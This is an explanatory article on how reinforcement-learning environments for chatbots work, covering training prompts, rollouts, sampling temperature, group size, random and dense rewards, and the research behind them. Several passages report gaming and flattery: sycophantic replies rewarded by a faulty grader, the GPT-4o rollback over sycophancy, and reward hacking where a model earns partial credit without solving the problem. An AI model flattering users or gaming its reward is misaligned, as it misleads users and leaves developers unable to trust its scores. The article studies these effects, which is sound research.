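# The parts of a reinforcement-learning environment for chatbots, and which of them shape behaviour

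## What a training environment is and how one training step runs

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program makes attempts, receives a score for each one, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more common. Chatbot developers use it late in training. The chatbot answers a prompt, a grader scores the answer, and an update to the network's weights makes similar answers more or less likely. The training environment is the machinery around the model that supplies the prompts, continues the conversation if there is more than one turn, and scores the result.

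A chatbot usually goes through two stages of training before reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and fluency. In supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, it learns to imitate example answers, so that it replies to a question instead of continuing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives this order for ChatGPT, with reinforcement learning third. SFT requires someone to write good answers, whereas reinforcement learning only requires a way to rate answers, which is often much easier to get. In classical reinforcement learning, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the program starts out behaving at random, whereas a chatbot can already write when this stage begins. Much of the training therefore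 strengthens some existing habits and weakens others.

The technique was used on video games and simulated robots before chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and asked which looked better. They trained a network to predict the answers and used its output as the reward. The method needed feedback on less than 1 per cent of the program's interactions, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. After other researchers had tried the idea on summaries, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3 and a broad mix of customer requests. They used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model (the network that predicts people's preferences)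 and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Their labellers preferred the resulting InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. The Chinese company DeepSeek then removed human judgement from the reward for mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first model, R1-Zero, which skipped SFT and learned from programs that checked its answers. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but it mixed English with Chinese and wrote poorly on general topics. For R1, DeepSeek therefore restored SFT and added reward models for helpfulness and safety. Developers now commonly combine several graders. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things it rates. Lambert reports that some developers now train a separate specialist model for each domain, then merge them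 all into one.

### One training step

Suppose a user writes, "I am quitting my job tomorrow to sell this product. Good plan?" and the model has only four possible replies. A real model has more than anyone could list, but four are enough to show how a training step works.

| Reply | Gist | Probability under the starting model | Score from a quality grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, candid | "Don't resign tomorrow. Find out first whether it sells." | 10% | 0.8 |
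| B, balanced | "There is a case for and against. How long would your savings last?" | 30% | 0.6 |
| C, flattering | "What a brave decision. Go for it!" | 50% | 0.2 |
| D, evasive | "Only you can decide that." | 10% | 0.4 |

The starting model is the model before reinforcement learning begins. In this example, it gives half of its probability to the reply with the lowest score. The figures are made up, but the fault is real. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic.

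A training step begins by drawing from a set of prompts. The prompts don't need example answers, and the 31,000 that Ouyang and colleagues used for this stage had no human labels. The model then samples one or more replies, so each possible reply appears about as often as its probability implies. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, meaning a probability distribution over replies to a given prompt, and they call each sampled reply a rollout. Four rollouts for the question above might be C, C, B and A. Rollouts for the same prompt form a group.

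The grader now gives each rollout a number, the reward. The grader may be a reward model, a program that checks the answer against a known solution, or another language model given marking instructions. The training system then converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better each rollout scored than expected. Many current systems use the group's average reward as the expected score, so the balanced reply B gets a positive advantage when grouped with two flattering replies, but a negative one when all the other replies are candid.

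Finally, the update adjusts the weights so that tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become somewhat more probable and those in rollouts with a negative advantage somewhat less. The next step starts from the changed model with new prompts. The sequence includes no correct answer for the model to copy and no check on the grader's score. If the grader had given C the 0.8 and A the 0.2, the same arithmetic would have pushed the model towards flattery.

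For R1-Zero, each step used 32 questions with 16 replies to each, or 512 replies, and training ran for 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million graded replies. To save time, DeepSeek sampled 8,192 replies at once and split them into 16 batches, one per update, so the last batch in each set came from weights that were 15 updates out of date. Prime Intellect, a company that runs training jobs for customers, goes further. Its system generates replies for one step while it is still training on the previous one, and a long conversation can begin under one version of the model and finish under a later one. Such arrangements are meant to keep the hardware busy, not to change the chatbot's character. They complicate the update rule somewhat, because it has to allow for data from a slightly different model.

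### What the steps are meant to maximise

All these small updates push in one direction, and a single formula describes it:

$$
J(\theta) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]
$$

The objective is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Here $x$ is a prompt from the stock $D$, $\theta$ is the weights, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with those weights, $y$ is a reply sampled from it, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over all the prompts and replies that could be sampled. In the job example, the first term is the average of the four scores, each weighted by the current probability of its reply, so training can raise it only by moving probability from low-scoring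 replies to higher-scoring ones.

The second term compares the policy with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model, usually from the start of this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over replies sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. The penalty is meant to stop the policy from exploiting the grader's mistakes with replies the reference model would be very unlikely to produce.

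Versions of the formula differ in small ways. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward by a constant instead of multiplying the penalty by it, which doesn't change the best policy. Ouyang and colleagues added a third term for the main InstructGPT models, which rewarded the model for assigning high probability to ordinary pretraining text. They added it because reinforcement learning alone had made the model worse at some standard language tests.

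The formula also gives a rough first way to sort the design choices. It contains the prompts, the grader, the reference model and $\beta$, so changing any of them can change which policy counts as best. Because the update rule isn't in the formula, two sound update rules run to convergence would in principle reach the same policy, and would differ only in how much compute they used and how stable training was.

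This argument is weaker for real training runs, because they stop early, when the budget runs out or the test results look good, and learn only from replies that the model happened to sample. Clay and colleagues trained several models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only the complete quotation. A model that produced it in 3.5 per cent of samples before training reached 99.9 per cent. Another that never produced it before training still never did afterwards, because no rollout contained the quotation and earned the reward. The outcome can therefore depend on which replies the model samples during training, and so on the starting model and the sampling method.

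### One decision or many

Textbook reinforcement learning deals with long chains of decisions. A program steering a cart with a pole balanced on it pushes left or right, the cart moves, and the next push has to deal with the new position. Text generation can take the same form: the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. But in a single-turn chat nothing happens between one token and the next except that the text gets longer by one token. No outside event intervenes, and the reward usually arrives only when the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply is simply the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

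$$
\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),
$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before the $t$-th. One can therefore treat the entire reply as one choice. Statisticians call a problem of this kind a contextual bandit, after the one-armed bandit in a casino: look at the situation, pull one lever, collect the payout, and start afresh with an unrelated situation. Ouyang and colleagues described their set-up as a bandit environment in just this sense. It presented a random customer prompt, took one response, returned a reward and ended the episode.

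With several turns there is a second writer. Let $h_k$ be everything written before the model's $k$-th reply $y_k$, and let $u_{k+1}$ be the user's next message. The probability of a conversation with $K$ replies is then

$$
D(x)\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}\pi_\theta(y_k\mid h_k)\;\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}p(u_{k+1}\mid h_k,\,y_k).
$$

Training adjusts only the $\pi_\theta$ factors. The $p$ factors belong to the user and determine where a given reply leads. After reply C, the person in the example may write back that the resignation letter is already in the boss's inbox. After B, they may mention four months of savings. The model's first reply leads to these different situations, so the opening prompts alone no longer determine what the model practises on. Somebody also has to decide where the user's messages come from during training. In Prime Intellect's software, the builder writes a function that takes the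 conversation so far and returns the next message. For a chatbot, that function might call a second language model to play the user, whose habits then become part of the training too.

The score also becomes harder to interpret. If a chatbot opens with flattery, turns sensible at its third reply and earns a middling score at the end, the score does not show how much credit each reply deserves. This gets worse as the conversation gets longer. Clay and colleagues note that optimising a multi-turn conversation can easily involve more than 10,000 token choices, compared with 250 to 3,000 actions in the well-known systems for Go and StarCraft. However, the other party's response, rather than length alone, separates a multi-turn problem from a bandit problem. DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero 32,768 tokens for a single reply, and later twice that, but its training was still a bandit problem.

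Lambert says that learning from human preferences usually uses one-reply episodes. Interest in longer episodes is growing, according to Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people at AI laboratories and environment start-ups for the research organisation Epoch AI.

### What people mean by "environment"

The word "environment" has no settled meaning in this field. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses it narrowly, for whatever evaluates the model's output, most often a reward model. Prime Intellect uses it more broadly, for a software package with a set of prompts, a "harness" that controls how the model interacts with the task, and a collection of scoring functions. (It calls that collection a rubric, a word that most researchers reserve for a written list of marking criteria.) Barber and Denain define the environment as the set of actions open to the model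 together with the surroundings that determine their effects, such as a file system or a copy of a website. In their definition, the prompt and the grader make up the "task", which is separate from the environment. They add that people in the industry tend to treat training on human preferences as separate from environments, even though it has the same structure.

In its broadest sense, "environment" can mean the whole training loop. *The ultimate guide to RL environments* (Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues, 2026) compares software frameworks from six developers. In some, an environment is just a reward function. Others add tools and the multi-turn exchange, and others include an entire training pipeline, with its update rule. A claim that "the environment" made a chatbot sycophantic could therefore refer to the grader alone or to everything that happened after supervised fine-tuning.

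The middle meaning is the most useful for a chatbot. It puts the prompts, interaction and grading in the environment, and the update rule and reference model in the surrounding training loop. People divide the work the same way. Prime Intellect, for example, tells its customers that they only have to write the environment, because its own software handles the rest. The same environment can also serve as a test, since the prompts and grader still measure the model if it isn't updated.

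## Training prompts: which situations the model learns from

The stock of prompts, $D$ in the objective, determines which situations the model is trained on. If no prompt has a user announcing a rash decision, training never produces a flattering reply to such a user for a grader to mark down. The chatbot's later behaviour in that situation has to carry over from other prompts or from earlier training. The stock also determines how much each kind of request counts, because the objective averages over it. If nine prompts in ten are maths problems, a policy can do poorly on the rest and still score well.

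### Where the prompts come from

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues began with prompts written by their labellers, because customers of the original GPT-3 rarely sent it plain instructions. All the reinforcement-learning prompts came later, from what customers sent to an early version of InstructGPT. The team removed near-duplicates by finding prompts with long shared openings, and took at most 200 prompts from each customer so that heavy users could not dominate. The prompts therefore reflected what OpenAI's customers wanted at the time. Nearly half asked for a piece of text, and only about 8 per cent were chat.

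Recent mixtures depend much less on users. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the reinforcement-learning prompts along with them. The Think model reasons at length before it answers, while the Instruct model answers directly and is meant for everyday questions.

| Domain | Olmo 3 Think | Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Following explicit constraints | 30,186 (29%) | 38,000 (22%) |
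| Mathematics | 30,186 (29%) | 64,000 (37%) |
| Code | 23,110 (22%) | 20,000 (12%) |
| General chat | 21,387 (20%) | 49,950 (29%) |
| Total | 104,869 | 171,950 |

Even the everyday model got more mathematics than chat, probably in part because a program can easily check a sum or a word limit. WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with a chatbot, supplied only 7 per cent of the Think prompts and 11 per cent of the Instruct prompts. The rest of the chat portion consists of college exam questions and prompts from an older fine-tuning set, which the Olmo team had GPT-4.1 rewrite for clarity.

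Many of the coding prompts are partly synthetic. A language model rewrote each problem, wrote a solution and then wrote tests. The team ran the tests on the solution, kept the problem if more than 80 per cent of them passed, and deleted the tests that failed. This removes many bad problems and tests, but it also means that the model's solution passes every remaining test, including any that share its mistakes.

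Smaller projects aimed at open-ended conversation use different proportions. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 13,000 training prompts: 5,000 for instruction following, 5,000 for writing and 3,000 synthetic requests for help with a decision. The question about quitting a job would belong in the last group, which makes up 23 per cent of the prompts.

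Developers also rewrite real requests so that they can be graded. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) give "explain machine learning" as an example of a request too broad to grade, since nobody could list what every good answer contains. When a model was simply asked to make such requests more specific, it invented guidelines and documents, and the grading criteria then mostly tested whether the chatbot refused to answer. Zhang and colleagues instead extracted key points from the answers of four stronger models and built a scenario around one or two of those points, with a role, constraints and concrete data. After training on 8,000 such prompts, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 76.5 on the difficult prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, compared with 71.0 before reinforcement learning and 68.6 after training with the original wording. The grading criteria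 changed along with the prompts, so the 7.9-point gap between the two training methods reflects the combined effect of new wording and new criteria.

### System prompts and personas

The developer of a deployed chatbot usually places a system prompt before the user's message. This is a standing instruction such as "You are a careful financial adviser" or "You are an upbeat career coach". Both texts are part of $x$ in the objective, so the job question becomes a different prompt under each instruction, with its own group of rollouts. A good reply to one may be a poor reply to the other. If all the training prompts use the same system prompt, the model gets no direct practice in telling different system prompts apart.

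Logged conversations also contain personas. In an intermediate set of 57,819 chat prompts, the Olmo team found 4,560 appearances of four characters from the same video game: Natsuki (1,284), Monika (1,243), Sayori and Yuri. Evidently a few enthusiasts had used the logged chatbot heavily for role-play. The team cut every character to at most ten instances. Ouyang and colleagues limited prompts per customer out of the same concern, because raw logs give more weight to people who type more.

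The words around a question can greatly affect a model's performance even when they carry no information. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that prompting Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with the dummy Latin that typesetters use to fill a page raised its score by 19.4 percentage points over its default prompt, with no further training. The test was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A chatbot's behaviour under one system prompt is therefore weak evidence about its behaviour under another, and an apparent gain from training may partly come from making up for a prompt that suited the model badly.

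### Choosing the proportions

The Olmo team trained on one dataset at a time for 500 to 1,000 steps, watched the test scores, and then combined the promising datasets in roughly equal amounts by domain, with a little extra for mathematics and instruction following. They tuned this mixture on the 7-billion-parameter model and reused it for the 32-billion one. Each run was too expensive to allow a full search over proportions, so the percentages in the table are best read as informed guesses.

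The broad mix of prompts did affect the results. When the team trained only on prompts with checkable constraints, scores rose on IFEval, which tests whether replies obey instructions about format and length, but fell on AlpacaEval, which uses a model to judge the quality of chat replies. Training on the full mixture produced a similar IFEval score without lowering the AlpacaEval score. Training rewards in each domain were lower with the full mixture than in single-domain runs, yet test scores were as good or better. *Olmo 3* interprets this as a sign that mixing prevents some reward hacking, in which a model increases its reward in ways the designers did not intend.

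Zhang and colleagues observed a similar trade-off. Training on user requests with added checkable constraints raised the IFEval score from 84.0 to 89.4 but lowered the score on difficult Arena-Hard prompts from 71.0 to 63.8. Both comparisons show that a narrow environment can damage behaviour outside its domain. But because each left out the grader that judges chat along with the chat prompts, we can't tell how much of the damage comes from the prompts.

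### Difficulty

A prompt can be on the right subject and still teach nothing. Suppose a program marks each reply 1 or 0, and the update compares each rollout with the average of its group. If all eight rollouts succeed, each one equals the average and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight fail. For a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$, and a group of $G$ independent rollouts, the chance of such a uniform group is

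$$
P_{\text{uniform}} = p^{G} + (1-p)^{G}.
$$

The average number of pairs with one success and one failure, $G(G-1)\,p(1-p)$, roughly measures how much there is to compare.

| Chance of solving the prompt | Uniform groups of eight | Average success–failure pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 14.0 |
| 62.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |
| 80% | 17% | 9.0 |
| 90% | 43% | 5.0 |
| 99% | 92% | 0.6 |

The table is symmetrical, so a prompt the model solves 10 per cent of the time yields as many uniform groups as one it solves 90 per cent of the time. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) proves that a pass rate of 50 per cent is best by both measures and two others.

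The same arithmetic applies to habits such as flattery. If a grader only marks replies as flattering or not, and the model flatters 90 per cent of the time on some prompt, 43 per cent of its groups of eight will contain only flattering replies. Those groups provide no correction, because every reply gets the same score. Model judges that give scores between 0 and 1 produce fewer exact ties, so chat groups usually do yield an update, but when the eight replies are nearly identical, the differences in score may be mostly grading noise.

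Developers deal with uniform groups at different stages. For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, the Olmo team sampled eight replies to each prompt before reinforcement learning started and dropped every prompt with a pass rate above 62.5 per cent, meaning six or more correct. This adds little computation during training, but the estimates become less accurate as the model improves. Dynamic sampling instead discards uniform groups as they occur and keeps sampling until the batch is full. It always reflects the current model, but as *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the system has already used computation to generate the replies it discards. That paper's method predicts the pass rate before sampling. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a predictor called KGPS that treats its estimates as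 less certain as the model changes, and reports that it needs 83 per cent fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling. The survey's main caution is that a prompt's difficulty depends on the model, so its pass rate can change during training.

Discarding a group whose rollouts all received the same reward doesn't change the reward's contribution to the update, because that group would have contributed nothing. It mainly saves computing and keeps batches the same size. Stricter cut-offs also discard prompts that would have produced an update, so they change which situations the model learns from. *ReNCE* (2026) reports better results from using only prompts on which at least half the rollouts were wrong, and QUBRIC keeps prompts with pass rates between 20 and 50 per cent. Both rules favour harder prompts. The formula for how much signal a prompt produces is symmetrical, so it gives no reason for this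 preference, but it doesn't measure how useful the lesson is.

More signal also does not guarantee more learning. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how many training steps each prompt contributed to. Prompts on which models improve slowly averaged 2.14 contributing steps per run, compared with 3.13 for prompts that the model learned and 5.26 for easy ones. But 35 of the 156 slow prompts contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt, so a shortage of mixed groups does not explain why the model improved slowly on them.

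### Training on random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested how much of the improvement comes from the grader by replacing it with progressively worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, an update rule based on group averages, and measured accuracy on MATH-500. The model started at 49.4 per cent. After 300 steps, the gains were as follows.

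| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Rewarding replies at random, regardless of their content, still produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct marking. This worked whether 70 per cent of replies were rewarded or only one in a thousand, although the speed varied. With no rewards, the model did not change, because all the replies in each group received the same score.

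Much of the gain came from the model's existing habit of writing Python code. Before training, it wrote code in 65 per cent of its answers, though it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for answers without it. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6 per cent. To test whether using code raised accuracy, Shao and colleagues made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", and accuracy rose by 15 points without any training. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model without this skill, from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. Random and wrong-answer rewards also improved the Llama and OLMo 2 models little or not at all.

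Correct marking had an extra effect on Qwen, whose use of code first rose and then fell as the model became better at solving problems in words. The difference between correct marking and the other rewards was also clearer on the 2025 AIME, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. On that test, the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to the clip, a limit on how far an update may move a token's probability from its value at sampling time. The first version had left the exact mechanism open. The limit is proportional, so a common token has more room to rise than a rare one, and training can strengthen common habits even when the reward is noise. When they disabled the clip, random rewards gave no reliable gain in 650 steps, although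 individual runs went up or down by luck. They reject the explanation that most of the rewarded replies happen to be good, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. If most of the rewarded replies are good, so are most of the penalised ones, and the pushes cancel on average.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes unreliable results of this kind to test questions that had leaked into the training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that the training activates memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) counters that its own training sets do not appear among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, and finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how concentrated the policy is. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the baseline, arguing that a gain from training should at least exceed what a few worked examples in the prompt achieve without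 any training. The dummy-Latin result lends their objection some support, since 19.4 points is close to 21.4.

Clay and colleagues tested whether the prompts determined the outcome. They gave every rollout a random reward between 0 and 1 and compared a narrow set of 100 mathematics prompts with a broad set of 10,000 prompts. The broad set came from WildChat for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and for OLMo 3 it was an even split of mathematics, code and instruction following from that model's own training mix. On Qwen, training on the narrow set reproduced the gains, while training on the broad set barely improved results on MATH and worsened them on AMC, another benchmark of competition problems.

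OLMo 3 did badly with both stocks, but the broad one damaged more of its abilities. With the broad stock, the fine-tuned model's scores collapsed at around step 400 on all three tests: GSM8K (school-level word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and IFEval. With the narrow stock, GSM8K fell from 86 to about 32 per cent by step 400, while MMLU fell only from about 65 to 62 and IFEval from about 79 to 77.

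They explain the contrast by entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's choices are:

$$
H = -\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\log_2 \pi_\theta(y\mid x).
$$

In the job example, the starting probabilities of 10, 30, 50 and 10 per cent give an entropy of 1.69 bits. An even spread over the four replies gives 2 bits, and 97 per cent on one reply with 1 per cent on each of the others gives 0.24. Clay and colleagues argue that random rewards across many kinds of prompt end up reinforcing every reply to every prompt, so the policy drifts towards an even spread and loses what it had learned. Repeating a few prompts instead makes its likeliest answers even likelier, which helps if those answers were good. In line with this, the entropy they measured rose with the broad set of prompts, while with the narrow set it stayed low for Qwen and fell slightly for OLMo 3. Entropy also took longer to rise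 in models that had been through more fine-tuning.

The evidence that the stock of prompts changed the result is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation of why. The explanation assumes that likely replies are rewarded more often by chance, but Shao and colleagues reject that argument because those replies are penalised just as often. It also does not account for why a model that started at 86 per cent on GSM8K lost more than half its score, when becoming surer of its usual answers should have helped it. The two stocks differed in both size and breadth. Clay and colleagues regard the repetition as part of the mechanism, but separating the effects of size and breadth would require a run on 10,000 mathematics prompts or on 100 mixed ones.

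Random rewards are valuable as controls. They show that a higher score on a mathematics test does not prove that the grader taught the model any mathematics, and that a result on Qwen alone may not hold for other models. They are a poor guide to how a given set of prompts will affect a model once the grader's scores carry information, and Clay and colleagues themselves say that the conditions for a gain do not apply to most real training. Random and real rewards can also harm different skills. Random rewards on mathematics prompts ruined mathematics and left other skills nearly intact, whereas in the Olmo team's experiment with working graders, rewards on constraint-following prompts improved constraint following and hurt general chat.

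## Rollouts: which replies the model tries

A grader can only score replies that the model writes. Those replies depend on the starting model, a few sampling settings and, in longer conversations, whoever writes the user's messages.

### Sampling a reply

The model writes one token at a time. At each position, the network computes a number $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampler turns these numbers into probabilities:

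$$
p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.
$$

It draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. $T$ is the temperature. At $T=1$ the draws follow the policy exactly, and at lower temperatures the likely tokens become more likely. If the four replies in the job example were single tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 would raise the flattering reply's probability from 50 to 64 per cent and cut the candid one's from 10 to 4.4 per cent. The chance of getting at least one candid reply in a group of eight would fall from 57 to 30 per cent.

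A low temperature therefore suits testing better than training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared several update rules using 128 prompts per step, eight replies per prompt and a temperature of 1.0. For their main tests, they lowered the temperature to 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens at each position.

Sampling stops when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit, which was 8,192 tokens in those training runs. A reply that reaches the limit is cut off, so a program that checks for a final answer finds none and gives zero, however good the reasoning was. The limit therefore favours shorter replies, even when the grader has no rule about length. Some graders also penalise length directly. In their film-quotation experiment, Clay and colleagues took away up to half the reward for a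 correct quotation if there was extra text around it.

### Group size and rare behaviour

If the model shows some behaviour with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $G$ independent replies is

$$
1-(1-p)^G.
$$

| Probability of the behaviour | 8 replies | 16 replies | 512 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 3.5% | 25% | 43% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 8% | 92% |
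| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.16% | 5% |

With groups of 16 replies, a behaviour that occurs in 0.5 per cent of replies appears in about one group in thirteen. If the grader only marks that behaviour as present or absent, the model learns nothing from the other twelve groups. If the grader gives intermediate scores, training on those twelve reinforces whichever common reply scored best, and the rare behaviour may become rarer.

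Group size also affects good replies that the model did not sample. Probabilities must sum to one, so raising the probability of some replies lowers that of others, including correct ones missing from the group. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed that in a single update to a single token choice, the sampled tokens always shift probability towards correct choices, while the unsampled ones can shift it either way. The effect of the unsampled tokens shrinks as the group grows, since a token with a probability of 1 per cent is missing from 16 draws 85 per cent of the time but from 512 draws only 0.6 per cent of the time.

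Liu and colleagues then tried larger groups on a 1.5-billion-parameter model from ProRL, an NVIDIA project on unusually long training runs. The model's scores had levelled off after 3,000 steps. Another 134 hours of training with groups of 16 replies per prompt raised its mathematics score from 61.7 to 62.0 and its coding score from 52.0 to 52.7. With groups of 512, the scores reached 62.6 and 53.3 after 98 hours, and 63.0 and 54.2 after 174. So the 32-fold increase in group size added a point or two. It required less extra computing than one might expect, because the hardware generates many replies to one prompt more efficiently than a few replies to many prompts, and because fewer groups had replies that all scored the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes, so the best value could lie between or beyond them.

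### Changing the starting model

Clay and colleagues tested how much the starting probability matters by altering it before reinforcement learning began. The target was the line from *Forrest Gump* about life and a box of chocolates. To raise its probability, they fine-tuned each model on film quotations, a fifth of which were the target. To lower it, they fine-tuned in the opposite direction, making the target as unlikely as possible. They then trained every version with a sparse reward, given only for complete success.

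| Model | Raised: before → after | Unmodified: before → after | Suppressed: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

The clearest case is Qwen3-8B, which ended at either 100 per cent or zero with the same grader and training method, depending on an earlier round of fine-tuning. It was also the largest of the four models, so size did not make up for a missing behaviour.

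Small but non-zero starting rates are harder to interpret. Clay and colleagues write that the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely, but its rate rose about twentyfold, from 0.48 to 10.0 per cent, and a longer run might have raised it much further. Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps, then improved quickly.

Developers deliberately influence which replies the model tries by fine-tuning it on good demonstrations before reinforcement learning. *What are RL environments and how to build them* (Daniel, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the training-software company Unsloth with NVIDIA, recommends this so that reinforcement learning doesn't waste time finding the right format by chance.

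### Giving partial credit

Another way to deal with rare success is a dense reward, which gives credit for partial progress. For the quotation, Clay and colleagues counted the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the reply into the target. If $D$ is that count and $n$ is the length of the longer text, the reward is $1-D/n$. Under this reward, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B produced the exact quotation 48.8 per cent of the time, compared with 10.0 per cent under the sparse reward. Qwen2-1.5B reached 7 per cent instead of 0.7. But the unmodified Qwen3-8B stayed at zero, and the version of Qwen3-1.7B that had already learned the quotation did worse than with the sparse reward, probably because a near-copy scored almost as high as an exact one.

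A second experiment used a single problem from the 2025 AIME: how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2-xy-6y^2=0$? The answer is 117. The sparse reward was 1 for that answer and 0 for anything else. For the dense reward, a language model with 32 billion parameters read each finished reply and checked for five steps, from setting up the factorisation to noticing that the two families of solutions both include the point (0, 0). The steps earned 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, with more for the later steps so that the model would not settle for the easy ones. The correct answer still earned 1. An answer of 118, which comes from counting (0, 0) twice, earned 0.6. A reply lost 0.3 for repeating the same reasoning without reaching the answer, and 0.5 for lacking a clearly marked final answer.

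| Share of correct answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Raised | Unmodified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| After sparse reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
| After step-by-step reward | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 128 samples, so the unmodified model went from about 5 correct answers to 13 under the sparse reward, a difference too small to be reliable, and to 118 under the dense reward, a reliable gain. The change of grader clearly mattered a great deal. The starting rate alone doesn't determine the outcome. Under sparse rewards, one model went from 3.5 per cent to near-perfect on the quotation, while another started at 3.9 per cent on the AIME problem and barely improved. This may be partly because a quotation is a single string to reinforce, whereas correct derivations differ from one another.

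A grader like this one takes a lot of work to build, though, because somebody has to solve the problem first and write down the steps. It also gives the model more ways to earn reward without succeeding. The suppressed model never reached 117 under the dense reward, but its average reward climbed to about 0.6. Clay and colleagues take this as a sign that it relearned the intermediate steps, but the wrong answer 118 also earns 0.6. Daniel and colleagues advise against partial credit in general and say that strict pass-or-fail rewards usually give the most stable training. The two positions are compatible if the model already succeeds fairly often, since partial credit then adds little except the risk of rewarding near misses.

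### Does training create behaviour or select it?

These experiments bear on a dispute about whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. Yue and colleagues argue for the second view. They measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability $s$, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct is $1-(1-s)^k$, the formula used above for groups.

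The choice of $k$ can change which model scores higher. Suppose a model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 16 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts, the original model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model can solve only one.

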